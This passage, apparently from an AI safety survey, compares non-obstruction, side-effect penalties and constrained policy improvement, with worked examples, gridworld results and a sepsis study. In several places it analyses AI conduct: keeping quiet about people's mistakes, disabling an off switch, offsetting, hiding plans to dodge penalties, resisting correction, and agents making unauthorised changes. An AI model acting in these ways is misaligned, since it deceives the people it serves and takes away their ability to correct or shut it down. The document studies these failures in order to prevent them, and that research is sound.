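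Silence may not be enough if people would discover the mistake anyway while the AI is on. Suppose they discover it in the third year, with the utopia half built, and could do much better for most goals from then on by abandoning it. If the AI keeps them to R, it obstructs them and breaks the rule in the third year, since they would then be better off without it. If it lets them change course, it breaks the rule at the start, because those who did want the utopia also hedge and end up below the 100 they would have had if the AI had never been on.

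The AI could avoid both violations by acting early. If it irreversibly fixes R in the first year, people who see their mistake in the third year can no longer gain by switching it off. Switching it off in the first year would not have helped them either, because they were still on course to build the utopia themselves. So no one, whatever their goal, would do better at any time with the AI off.

Collman emphasised that the AI would do this because it knew people would prefer a different outcome once they understood their situation. He thought such an AI would be obstructing them in the ordinary sense of the word.

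### What Turner's graph shows

Turner's main reply was that each point on the off-state line shows how well people would achieve one goal if they had that goal and tried their hardest, not how well a single default future scores on many goals. The line could stay flat even if the actual future were full of 1980s hair, provided that people who wanted something else would have built something else.

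A flat line also doesn't require the AI to compromise between goals. Turner pointed out that an AI could empower people for two opposite goals, P and −P, by giving them a lot of money and shutting itself off. They could then spend the money on getting more or less of something, depending on which they wanted.

On this reading, Collman's example requires the odd assumption that people would build the hairstyle utopia whatever they valued. They would have to be competent enough to avoid outright catastrophe but not competent enough to avoid this outcome. Turner expected people to find reasonable ways to pursue most goals. He relied partly on strategy-stealing, the assumption that people with one goal can usually copy the methods of gaining influence that work for another. Collman agreed that a single spike affecting all of S was unlikely, but he expected many narrow spikes, each at the expense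 of a few other goals.

If people could reach 90 on any of the eleven goals by trying, and the three policies kept the scores in the table, the strict rule would admit only C under Turner's baseline. C has the highest average of the three policies, whereas the only policy the rule admits under Collman's baseline has the lowest.

Turner acknowledged that the off-state comparison can go wrong in other ways. He described a world where people switch on a series of AIs built to make people click on advertisements, each of which makes most goals slightly harder to reach. A weak but well-meaning AI that arrives at the end barely helps, yet counts as non-obstructive because people have already lost much of their control over the future. Turner thought the right comparison was with the earlier state of affairs, such as the early twenty-first century.

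A related suggestion was that the baseline should be a world in which nobody ever builds a powerful optimiser for a human goal. Collman replied that such a world is hard to define, because biologically improved and more closely connected humans might themselves become powerful optimisers. He argued that if designers want the AI to do better than some moderate, flat standard, they should state that standard directly.

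He also thought spikes would reappear once other AIs existed. Suppose designers build an AI, X, and judge it against such a flat baseline. Someone else then builds Y, which serves only a few human goals. X allows this because the result still beats the baseline, and Y takes irreversible steps to secure its spike. If X must be non-obstructive from that moment on, it has to enforce the spike or shut down, even if it is powerful enough to undo what Y did.

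A fixed historical floor would avoid this problem, since Y could not raise it. But such a floor is probably low compared with what a powerful AI could achieve. R, B and C all meet a floor of 40, so the choice among them would again depend on the selection rule.

Turner's other defence was that he had offered non-obstruction as a tool for analysis, not as a constraint for an AI to obey. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but are not a way to get to the moon. He thought it mattered little that the inequality could give a bad result for some strange pairing of an AI with a human plan.

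Collman answered that an inequality on policies is a constraint, whatever its purpose, and that this one excludes behaviour people would want. His point has some force even if nobody builds the inequality into an AI. People presumably want a corrigible AI partly to help them notice their mistakes. If a useful warning counts as a harm under non-obstruction, then non-obstruction can't explain that part of corrigibility's appeal. Turner's narrower claim, that people value corrigibility because they don't want an AI to block their goals, could still be true.

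### If people plan badly

The dispute about the graph is largely about pol, the function that describes how a person would pursue each goal. Collman said nobody can assume pol(P) is any good at achieving P, since people can do their best and still fail catastrophically. If people reliably pursued every goal well, they would also build AIs well, and there would be no alignment problem.

Collman thought it would be no safer to assume good planning only for the purpose of the calculation. The AI could then choose a policy that empowers people who act well and has terrible consequences for everyone else. He compared this to putting people on a knife-edge between chasms and blaming them for falling. Suppose a policy gives people 95 on every goal if they make no mistakes and 0 otherwise. The policy passes a baseline of 90 if the calculation assumes flawless people, but if real people make a mistake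 half the time, their average is 47.5.

He applied the same point to Turner's gift of money. Suppose that people who want −P rely on software with a hidden absolute-value function that removes the minus sign, so the software pursues P. More money then makes things worse for them. The AI could help by telling them to wait and fix the bug, but if the delay made people who want P even slightly worse off, the strict rule would forbid the warning. Collman conceded that a generous margin would probably deal with this case.

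Turner replied that a corrigible AI would not save people with very bad plans either. He thought the point of corrigibility is to let people exert more influence through the AI, which is of little use if they exert it badly. He also thought that people's real-world plans are fairly reasonable for the goals that matter. Collman answered that a capable AI can improve a bad plan by giving people information. A poor starting plan is then a reason for the AI to inform people, but the rule may prevent this because someone with a different goal would lose a little.

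Carey and Everitt's non-obstruction theorem has a similar limitation, because it covers only goal changes that leave people vigilant. They observe that someone whose values have changed might pay less attention to the AI. In that case the theorem gives no guarantee, even if the AI is perfectly obedient.

Collman suggested a different baseline that would partly fix this. For each goal, the AI would have to do at least as well as people would with the AI off if they knew everything the AI knows. Well-informed people would be less likely to build the hairstyle utopia by mistake, and the AI would gain less by hiding what it knew. If well-informed people could reach 94 on the utopia and 60 on each of the other goals, R would fail while B and C would pass.

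He later doubted this repair too. If the AI assumes that people are better informed than they are, both in the baseline and when predicting the results of its own policy, it can again choose policies that would work only if people were that well informed. If it makes the assumption only in the baseline, this danger disappears, but an AI that does nothing may then fail the test, because real people know less than assumed and do worse than the baseline.

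Another commenter proposed that people tell the AI, as soon as it starts, that their goals are not on a spike. People who really wanted the hairstyle utopia would not say this, so the AI could give everyone who did say it a flatter set of options without making the enthusiasts worse off. Collman objected that people who said this would really be making a claim about their own competence, namely that they have no blind spots and never aim at a group of goals that leaves out their real one. People who had made that mistake would not know it, so the AI could not rely on what they told it.

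### Allowing a small loss

Turner and Collman agreed on an amendment that Turner had suggested. For every goal, the AI must leave people with, for example, at least 98 per cent of the attainable utility they would have if it were off. This allows a larger loss than the tiny decrease in Turner's original definition, and it would let an AI trade a small part of a spike for large gains elsewhere.

Collman thought this would settle the likely cases. He especially wanted people to have the chance to reflect for a long time before committing to a goal. He estimated that even with a few thousand years of reflection, people would probably lose less than 2 per cent of what they could achieve by optimising hastily from the start.

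That estimate makes sense only if payoffs depend on a very long future, which is hard to reconcile with the limits of a month or a year that Turner suggested for the comparison. Within one year, a decision to do nothing but reflect could prevent all the progress people would otherwise have made toward a goal. A short limit would also leave out any spike that formed later.

In the eleven-goal case, a 2 per cent margin lowers the floor for the utopia to 98. B passes, but C, which has the highest average, fails because it needs a 5 per cent margin. R still passes, so the designers also need a selection rule that ranks B above R. Collman wanted a way to calculate the margin that a given S requires. He would not care much whether the answer was 0.01 or 0.001 per cent, but an answer of 80 per cent would make him suspect that something strange was happening.

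A margin also permits losses with no compensating gain. A policy that scores 98 on the utopia and 39.2 on every other goal passes, even though it is worse for all eleven goals than leaving the AI off. Small losses can add up too. If the world switches on one AI after another, and each leaves people with 98 per cent of what they had just before, people will have less than half of what they started with after 35 AIs. Turner's story about advertising follows this pattern, which gives designers another reason to measure losses from a fixed point in the past.

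### Adding up the goals instead

In his original critique, Collman suggested that if the designers have chosen S well, the AI should maximise an integral over it. An integral is the continuous counterpart of a sum. In the notation used for non-obstruction, the AI would choose the policy π with the highest value of

∫ V(P, on | π) · w(P) dP

where P ranges over the goals in S and w(P) is the weight on each. With finitely many goals, this is the weighted criterion applied to attainable utilities. There is no baseline, so the AI has no reason to protect a spike merely because people would have created it.

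With equal weights, the AI would choose C from the table. It would have no need to hide people's mistake from them, since a warning that led them to hedge would raise the total. The proposal removes the difficulty Collman identified, but it also removes the protection for individual goals. Suppose a fourth policy scores 0 on the utopia and 100 on each of the other goals. Its average is 90.9, slightly above C's 90.5, so the AI would choose it and eliminate the enthusiasts' prospects to gain ten points on each of the other goals, even though people would get nothing if the utopia turned out to be what they really wanted.

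The result also depends on how the designers describe S. Suppose they list many slightly different hairstyle utopias as separate goals. These goals all have identical scores, and each has the same weight as each of the other ten. With 26 of them, B overtakes C, and with 176, R overtakes B, even though people's wishes haven't changed. A designer could correct for this by giving similar goals less weight, but would first need a way to decide which goals are similar.

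Collman later added a note that his proposal missed the point, because it looks nothing like corrigibility. Carey and Everitt quote an influential 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible AI at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It doesn't try to deceive or manipulate the programmers, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct any new AIs it creates. An AI that maximises an integral need not do any of this if it can get a higher total another way.

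The AI may even have a reason to resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) observes that most goals are better achieved if the AI keeps pursuing them, which gives it a reason not to accept changes to them. An integral over S is such a goal. If people decide that the designers chose the wrong weights or left something out of S, the AI can predict that a corrected version of itself would produce a lower total by the present weights. Because the integral adds up what people can achieve, the AI also has some reason to leave them in control, but only for the sake of goals already in S, and only if it expects people to use their control well.

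Researchers have found a similar weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the AI tries to maximise a person's utility while learning from their behaviour what that utility is. In their review of earlier work, Carey and Everitt report that such an AI has an incentive to follow the person's instructions if they are optimal. It may ignore them if the person is less rational, or if the AI started with inaccurate beliefs about what people might want. In the latter case, the AI's inaccurate beliefs can lead it to ignore an instruction meant to correct them.

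Designers could try to add corrigibility separately. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify a goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates to it. Training scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected updates, so the AI gains nothing by preventing one. In tests on simple navigation puzzles and on language models that write code, systems with the new goal accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and still performed well when no updates arrived. If the method worked for an integral over goals, the AI would accept correction because of the transformation, not the integral.

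Nayebi instead scores the elements of corrigibility separately from the AI's task. There are separate scores for deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and success at the task. The design adds them with weights so far apart that no gain on a lower-ranked score can make up for a loss on a higher one. Such an AI could not justify a lie by better results for ten goals, or by the single point that a hairstyle enthusiast would save. It might still stay silent about people's mistake unless its truthfulness score also penalised silence.

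### What Turner and Collman conceded

Turner agreed with Collman that non-obstruction preserves the tops of any spikes in S, and that an AI could do better than preserve them. He thought that empowering people broadly was one of the simplest ways to do better. Collman accepted that his software bug example was not an answer to the point Turner made with the gift of money, and said he had meant it only as an illustration.

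Collman expected spikes in the off-state line to be common inside S unless humanity solved the alignment problem very well by some other means. Turner disagreed, but said that his view of non-obstruction didn't depend on how common the spikes are. That question is hard to settle with evidence because it concerns what people would do with powers they don't yet have, for each of many goals they might turn out to hold.

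## Penalties for side effects and the baseline they use

Before he proposed non-obstruction, Turner worked on the more modest problem of keeping an AI from doing needless damage while it carries out a task. Someone who tells a robot to cross a room quickly may forget to mention the vase in its path. Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general side-effect penalty that lowers the robot's reward according to how far its actions change the world from some baseline. Starting in 2018, they tested such penalties on simulated reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

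### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that designers will get the reward wrong at first and correct it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked expensive equipment. They therefore want the robot to preserve its ability to achieve many other goals while it works, since the right goal probably depends on some of the same things as those goals.

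The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which act as the goal set. Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's attainable utility for goal i if it first takes action a in situation s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. For each action the agent earns

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward and λ is a weight that the designer sets. The upper sum is the total change in attainable utility compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the lower sum removes the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards.

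Suppose a robot must carry a part across a factory floor, and three auxiliary goals depend on the state of the floor. If the robot waits, the attainable utilities of these goals are 10, 6 and 4. If it takes the direct route, it earns a task reward of 1 but knocks over a pot of paint, and the utilities become 4, 2 and 4. If it takes a detour, it earns 0.9 and the utilities become 9, 6 and 5.

The direct route changes the attainable utilities by 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, half the baseline total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the robot scores 1 − 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.67. The detour changes them by 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, a tenth of the total, and scores 0.9 − 0.067, or about 0.83, so the robot takes the detour. It would go through the paint if λ were below 0.25, or if λ stayed at 0.67 and the reward for the direct route were 2 instead of 1. The method therefore penalizes side effects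 but doesn't forbid any of them.

Turner's first account of the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, contains a proof that helps explain why he penalized changes in other attainable utilities instead of forbidding them. If the goal set includes every computable utility function, an action that changes how well the agent can do at its own task always changes how well it could do at some other goal. An agent forbidden to change any other attainable utility could therefore do nothing useful.

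Non-obstruction concerns what a person could achieve, but the attainable utilities here are the agent's own. Turner considered measuring humanity's ability to reach its goals, but found that complicated and thought that using the agent's ability as a proxy gave better behaviour. However, an agent can preserve its own ability while reducing other people's. For example, a robot that locks a storeroom and keeps the only key can still reach everything inside, but nobody else can.

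### Penalising every change or only losses

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, charge the agent only for losses. Their goals are simply the possible states of the world. The reachability of a state y from a state x, written R(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and somewhere between if it needs time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The penalty for being in state x when the baseline state is b is

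(1/N) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all N states y. The agent's reward falls by this amount times a weight, β.

Because the formula discards gains, the penalty is zero exactly when every state is at least as reachable as it would be from the baseline, which is when the agent passes the no-decline rule. As in Turner's method, violations are penalized rather than forbidden, so a robot told to make an omelette can still break eggs if the reward is high enough. The penalty also grows with the damage. Earlier researchers had considered only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, a measure that penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

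The next table gives the fraction in Turner's formula for four changes, first as written and then counting only losses. Each set of three numbers lists the attainable utilities for three auxiliary goals.

| If the agent does nothing | After its action | Every change | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7 | 8, 8, 8 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
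| 9, 1, 1 | 8, 8, 8 | 1.36 | 0.09 |

Suppose each action earns a task reward of 1, doing nothing earns 0, and λ is 0.67. Under the penalty on every change, raising the low baseline of (2, 2, 2) to (8, 8, 8) earns 1 − 2.01 = −1.01, so the agent would do nothing instead. Reducing it to (0, 0, 0) earns 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, so the agent would do that. Losses can't add up to more than the baseline total, so the penalty for them never exceeds λ. The penalty for gains has no such limit, and it is largest from a low baseline because there is more to gain and the change is divided by a smaller total.

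The last row is the move that the strict no-decline rule ruled out in the four-policy example. A penalty on losses barely discourages this move, because only 1 of the 15 points of change is a loss. A penalty on every change is much larger, but 14 of the points it counts are gains.

Turner and his co-authors penalized gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If people are about to switch the agent off, it will soon be unable to reach any goal, so the do-nothing baseline is very low and disabling the switch would raise every attainable utility. People chose that low baseline, and the gain comes from the agent escaping their control. The formula treats this gain the same as one from a useful repair, because both increase what the agent could do.

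Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every difference can also hold an agent back from desirable changes. Some later designers have accepted the opposite risk, that some undesirable changes will go unpenalised. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, penalises its agent only for negative effects.

### Three baselines

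The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues show that this baseline can lead to a problem they call interference. In their simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent penalized for this change can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, even though its task has nothing to do with the meal.

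Comparing with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten anyway, but it creates another. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent gets a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. It does best to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This behavior is called offsetting, and the penalty encourages it here even though the baseline is a bad outcome.

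The third baseline is the world in which the agent skips only the current step. The penalty applies to the rescue only once, when the agent earns the reward, and after that the intact vase is part of the baseline. But a vase that the agent has broken also becomes part of the baseline, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to mend it. A penalty on every change would even apply to the repair.

Comparing one step at a time also misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it falls, skipping a step can no longer save it. Turner and his co-authors describe an off switch that the agent can disable in either of its first two steps. With a discount of 0.996, looking one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch at once, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the next step. The penalty is 250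 when the comparison is with an actual shutdown.

The remedy is to simulate both branches further ahead, with the agent doing nothing in either after the current step. Turner and colleagues compare the branches at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues average the comparison over all later times, giving distant ones less weight.

Doing nothing can also be disastrous. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road, and the car will crash if nobody steers it. If the baseline is doing nothing, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. A penalty on every change from that baseline would wrongly penalize steering, because steering keeps goals within reach that a crash would end. Following the road would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues say that such defaults are hard to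 define without reference to the task.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that these baselines are reference points for measuring an agent's impact, not standards for judging its performance. A bad outcome can be a reference point, but only if the penalty doesn't push the agent back towards that outcome and still applies to other damage.

### The gridworld experiments

Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi restaurant, the vase on the belt and a board where a box blocks the way. On the box board, the shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes. A hidden score also counted side effects, and was rescaled so that 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour.

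With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the restaurant, 0.98 with the vase and 0 with the box. Relative reachability and the attainable-utility penalty both raised the box score to nearly 1. With the starting state as baseline, the agent scored 0 in the restaurant under both penalties because it took the sushi. With the never-acted baseline, it scored 0 on the vase board under relative reachability, except in one version that ignored how long it takes to reach a state and counted only losses. The agent can always put a rescued vase back on the belt, so that version did not penalize the rescue, and the agent had no penalty to offset. Under both penalties, the agent did well on all three boards when the baseline assumed it skipped only the present step.

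Turner and his co-authors used five boards. In four, the agent had to reach a goal square without causing a side effect, a different one on each board: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase and not put it back. They drew 30 auxiliary goals at random for each trial. Every agent in the table except the one with no penalty planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board.

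| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility preservation | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Same, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Same, never-acted baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
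| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

Each change to the method causes a failure we would expect from the arguments above. Relative reachability fails two of the five tests because the version tested counted only losses and used the never-acted baseline. Turner and his co-authors expect it to pass all five with their design choices.

The random goals worked surprisingly well. Five were enough, even though none was about crates or people. This supports the view that most goals depend on the same things, so an agent that protects a few goals also protects many others.

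The two sets of results conflict only on whether an agent with the starting-state baseline disables the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues found that it did not, but in the table it does. The weight on the penalty may explain the difference. Turner and his co-authors report that their agent left the switch alone when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score, which a designer outside a simulation could not do because no hidden score would be available.

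Turner himself relayed the criticism that passing such tests proves about as much as an AI learning to play tic-tac-toe. Small boards also give an agent few ways to cheat. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists some that a cleverer agent might find, such as delaying an effect until the penalty no longer counts it, or hiding a plan so that people don't react to it. Hiding a plan resembles the silence in Collman's example. Turner suggested also penalising any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its own goal.

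### Larger tests

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible in environments much bigger than a gridworld. Turner's penalty needs only one estimate of attainable utility per auxiliary goal. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied it to SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated boards whose patterns grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, though its performance was modestly lower. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, judged the first results promising for some types of side effect but thought important problems remained.

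Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replaced attainable utilities with scores from weaker overseers and raised λ whenever an action turned out badly.

Side effects are still common among agents without such a penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found that they made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The test compares what the agent changed with what the user allowed, so it doesn't depend on what would have happened without the agent.

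### Agents that consider others

The methods so far protect the agent's own options. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), for instance, the agent earns extra reward for keeping tasks possible that it might have to do later. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead protects the prospects of other agents, who carry on from whatever state the acting agent leaves when it finishes its task. The acting agent has a list of value functions, V, each giving the reward that someone could expect from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each, so it doesn't need to know who the other agents are.

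Leaving out the discount for time, the acting agent maximises α₁ times its own reward plus α₂ times a summary of the others' prospects. The two weights are called caring coefficients. The summary can take several forms:

- Expected: Σ P(V) · V(end), the average prospect in the final state.
- Worst case: the lowest V(end) on the list.
- Capped: Σ P(V) · min(V(end), V(start)), which counts losses from the starting state but no gains above it.

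The four policies from the first section show how much these can differ. Suppose the three goals belong to other agents, are equally probable, and start at (9, 1, 1).

| Policy | Scores | Expected | Worst case | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9, 2, 2 | 4.3 | 2 | 3.7 |
| X | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Y | 10, 3, 3 | 5.3 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Z | 5, 10, 10 | 8.3 | 5 | 2.3 |

The expected form favours Z and the worst-case form favours X. The capped form prefers W and Y, the two policies that pass the no-decline rule, and scores both the same as changing nothing. Like the rule, it protects the spike, but a large enough reward for the acting agent could outweigh the loss. With the low baseline (1, 1, 1), the capped form gives all four policies a score of 1, so the choice depends only on the acting agent's own reward.

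Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld where several agents enter at different points to play with a doll, and the first must leave it somewhere for the next. Under the expected form, the first agent left the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case form, it reduced the doll's distance from the agent furthest away. Under the capped form, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one agent worse off.

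In another experiment, two agents each needed the only key to a workshop. When the first agent ignored the second, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point, to −25, and raised the second's by 90, to −33. With α₁ at 1, the first agent returned the key when α₂ was between 1/90 and 1. When α₂ was above 1, it let the second agent go first, and the scores became −33 and −25. If the selfish outcome were the baseline, a no-decline rule that covered both agents would forbid returning the key, because the first agent would lose a point.

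A high caring coefficient can also make an agent help one party in a way that leaves another worse off. In a third gridworld, the shortest path to the exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the acting agent crossed the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it went around. With a coefficient of 10 it also gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the long way too.

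Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues admit that they have no general way to set these coefficients, because different agents may earn rewards on very different scales. They also leave open where a realistic list of value functions would come from. The summary counts only when the acting agent finishes, so an agent that expects a bad score may have a reason never to finish.

### Ranking low impact above the task

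In all these designs, a high enough task reward can outweigh any amount of damage. Nayebi's design for corrigible agents tries to prevent this by ranking low impact above success at the task. Its low-impact score adapts Turner's penalty to an AI that is unsure what state the world is in. In the 2026 version, the score averages the absolute differences in a set of auxiliary utilities between what the AI expects after its action and what it would expect if it did nothing for one step. Nayebi's earlier version compared against the present state, so it would also have penalized the AI for changes it did not cause.

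The ranking comes from the weights. If task utility lies between −B and B, the weight on low impact, α₄, must satisfy

α₄ > (2B / |c|) · α₅

where α₅ is the weight on the task and c is a fixed impact score between −1 and 0. With B = 1, α₅ = 1 and c = −0.1, α₄ must be above 20. An impact of 0.1 then costs more than 2 points, which is the most that the AI could gain on the task. If α₄ is 21, an impact of 0.01 costs only 0.21, and a better result on the task can make up for that. The ordering is therefore strict only for impacts above a certain size, and smaller ones pass much as they would under a margin.

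The strict ordering makes it harder for the AI to improve on a low baseline. Under Turner's formula, a designer can allow a valuable improvement by lowering λ or offering a larger reward for it, but under Nayebi's, no task reward can justify an improvement that moves the auxiliary utilities too far. How many improvements this rules out depends on which utilities the designer includes. Nayebi suggests some that concern control, such as the chance that someone switches the AI off and whether the AI's values stay the same, and an AI could improve many other things without affecting these.

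But control can also be low at the baseline. The score for preserving the off switch, which ranks even higher than low impact, falls whenever the AI raises or lowers the probability that the switch works. An AI that repaired a broken switch would therefore lose points.

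## Retraining a system already in use: medical treatment and language models

When a hospital wants software to recommend treatments, or a company retrains a language model, the natural baseline is the present policy. Most side-effect penalties instead compare an agent with one that does nothing, which is of little use here because the hospital's doctors already treat patients and the company already has a model. Designers usually know the present policy's results only from records and have to estimate the results of any new policy, so they can't directly check whether a utility has fallen.

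### Learning from recorded decisions

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, study a system that learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions and cannot try anything out for itself. It has d objectives, each with its own reward. Jₖ(π) is the expected total of reward k under policy π, with later rewards discounted, and π_b is the old policy, which produced the records. The user gives each objective a weight λₖ, and the system looks for the policy with the highest value of

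λ₁J₁(π) + … + λ_dJ_d(π)

among those that satisfy

P(Jₖ(π) − Jₖ(π_b) > −ζ for every k, given the data) > 1 − δ

Here ζ is a small margin and δ is the risk that the user accepts. If δ is 0.1, the chance that some objective falls by more than ζ may be up to 10 per cent.

This approach combines the two criteria. The no-decline rule determines which policies are admissible, and the weighted sum ranks them. Satija and colleagues include the no-decline rule because users can make mistakes when they set the weights. They add that a floor under the weighted total would not be enough because a very large gain on one objective could hide a loss on another.

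They describe two ways to enforce the requirement. The stay-close method keeps the new policy near the old one wherever the records are thin. It builds a statistical model from the data and calculates an error bound e(x, a) for each action a in each situation x. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of times the action appears in the records. In every situation, the new policy must satisfy

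Σ e(x, a) · |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions and ε is an allowance for change. If doctors gave one treatment 400 times and another only 4 times, the second has an error bound ten times as large, so raising its probability uses up ten times as much of the allowance. According to the model, the new policy must also do no worse than the old one on any objective in any situation. This is stricter than a floor under each total, because the system cannot lose a little on an objective with one kind of patient and win it back with another.

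The accompanying proof limits the loss on each objective to ε · v_max / (1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where v_max is the largest value an objective can have and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, as in the experiments, even an ε of 0.01 allows a loss as large as v_max. The guarantee is therefore very loose at the settings used, and the main evidence for the method is how well it performed in the experiments.

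The lower-bound method divides the records into two parts, uses the first to find a promising policy and tests that policy on the second. The test estimates what the policy would have achieved by giving more weight to recorded cases in which the doctors happened to act as it would. For each objective it then requires

estimate − allowance for error ≥ average result of the old policy

To keep the overall risk below δ, the test allows a risk of δ/d for each of the d objectives. The method also tests mixtures of the new policy and the old one. It returns the best candidate that passes, or keeps the old policy if none does.

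Suppose there are two objectives, δ is 0.1 and an estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The allowance is then about 1.65 points, and a policy passes only if its estimated improvement over the old one is at least that large. With a hundred times as many records, the allowance would be about 0.17 points. This version of the rule therefore requires an estimated improvement on every objective, including any the designers would be content to leave unchanged. The old policy would normally fail this test, and the method returns it only as a fallback.

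### Random grids and old policies of varying quality

Satija and colleagues tested both methods on 100 random 10-by-10 grids. The agent earned 1,000 points for reaching the far corner and lost one point for each step that didn't reach it. A second reward subtracted one point for each step the agent spent in a pit. The old policy mixed the best policy with random moves, and the best policy's share ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. The agent learned from 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 recorded journeys. A new policy failed if it did worse than the old one on either reward.

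The plain weighted sum failed often no matter how many records it had, because nothing in the method protects the two rewards separately. Another version required that neither reward fall in the estimated model, but it made no allowance for the model's errors. It failed often when records were scarce and less often as they accumulated. Both constrained methods kept the failure rate below 10 per cent at every data size, although the stay-close method failed more often when ε was 1 than when it was 0.1. Both improved on the old policy only modestly with few records and more with many. With settings tuned to each case, the stay-close method improved on the old policy more than the lower-bound method did from the same data.

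Violations were more common when the old policy was better, because a good policy is harder to beat on both rewards at once. But a poor old policy can also make learning harder, since it may rarely have taken the actions that a good policy would take. The stay-close method then keeps the new policy near the old one in the situations where a change might help most.

A lopsided old policy would cause the same problem here as in the earlier cases. If the old agent reached the corner in the fewest possible steps by running straight through the pits, every detour would fail the strict rule, however many pits it avoided.

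In a smaller test on ten boards, the results followed the same pattern with up to 17 objectives. With more than 17, both methods became so conservative that they only returned the old policy.

### Treating sepsis

The hospital experiment used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses are uncertain. Satija and colleagues grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the treatments into 25 combinations of doses. The first reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The second subtracted 10 points for each treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times to patients in the same state.

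The next table shows estimated results for patients whose records the system was not trained on. Higher survival scores and lower rare-treatment costs are better. The first weight is for survival and the second is for avoiding rare treatments.

| Weights | Method | Survival score | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Doctors (the baseline) | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| 1, 0 | Plain weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 |
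| 1, 0 | Stay-close | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| 1, 0 | Lower-bound | 66.0 | 13.4 |
| 1, 1 | Plain weighted sum | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| 1, 1 | Stay-close | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| 1, 1 | Lower-bound | 86.4 | 2.6 |
| 0, 1 | Plain weighted sum | 58.3 | 0.0 |
| 0, 1 | Stay-close | 76.1 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | Lower-bound | 76.5 | 0.1 |

The plain weighted sum met both floors only with equal weights. It doubled the use of rare treatments when survival had all the weight, and lowered survival when the rare-treatment objective had all the weight. In a fourth test, both weights were zero, so the sum ignored both objectives, and it did worse than the doctors on each. The constrained methods met both floors in every test.

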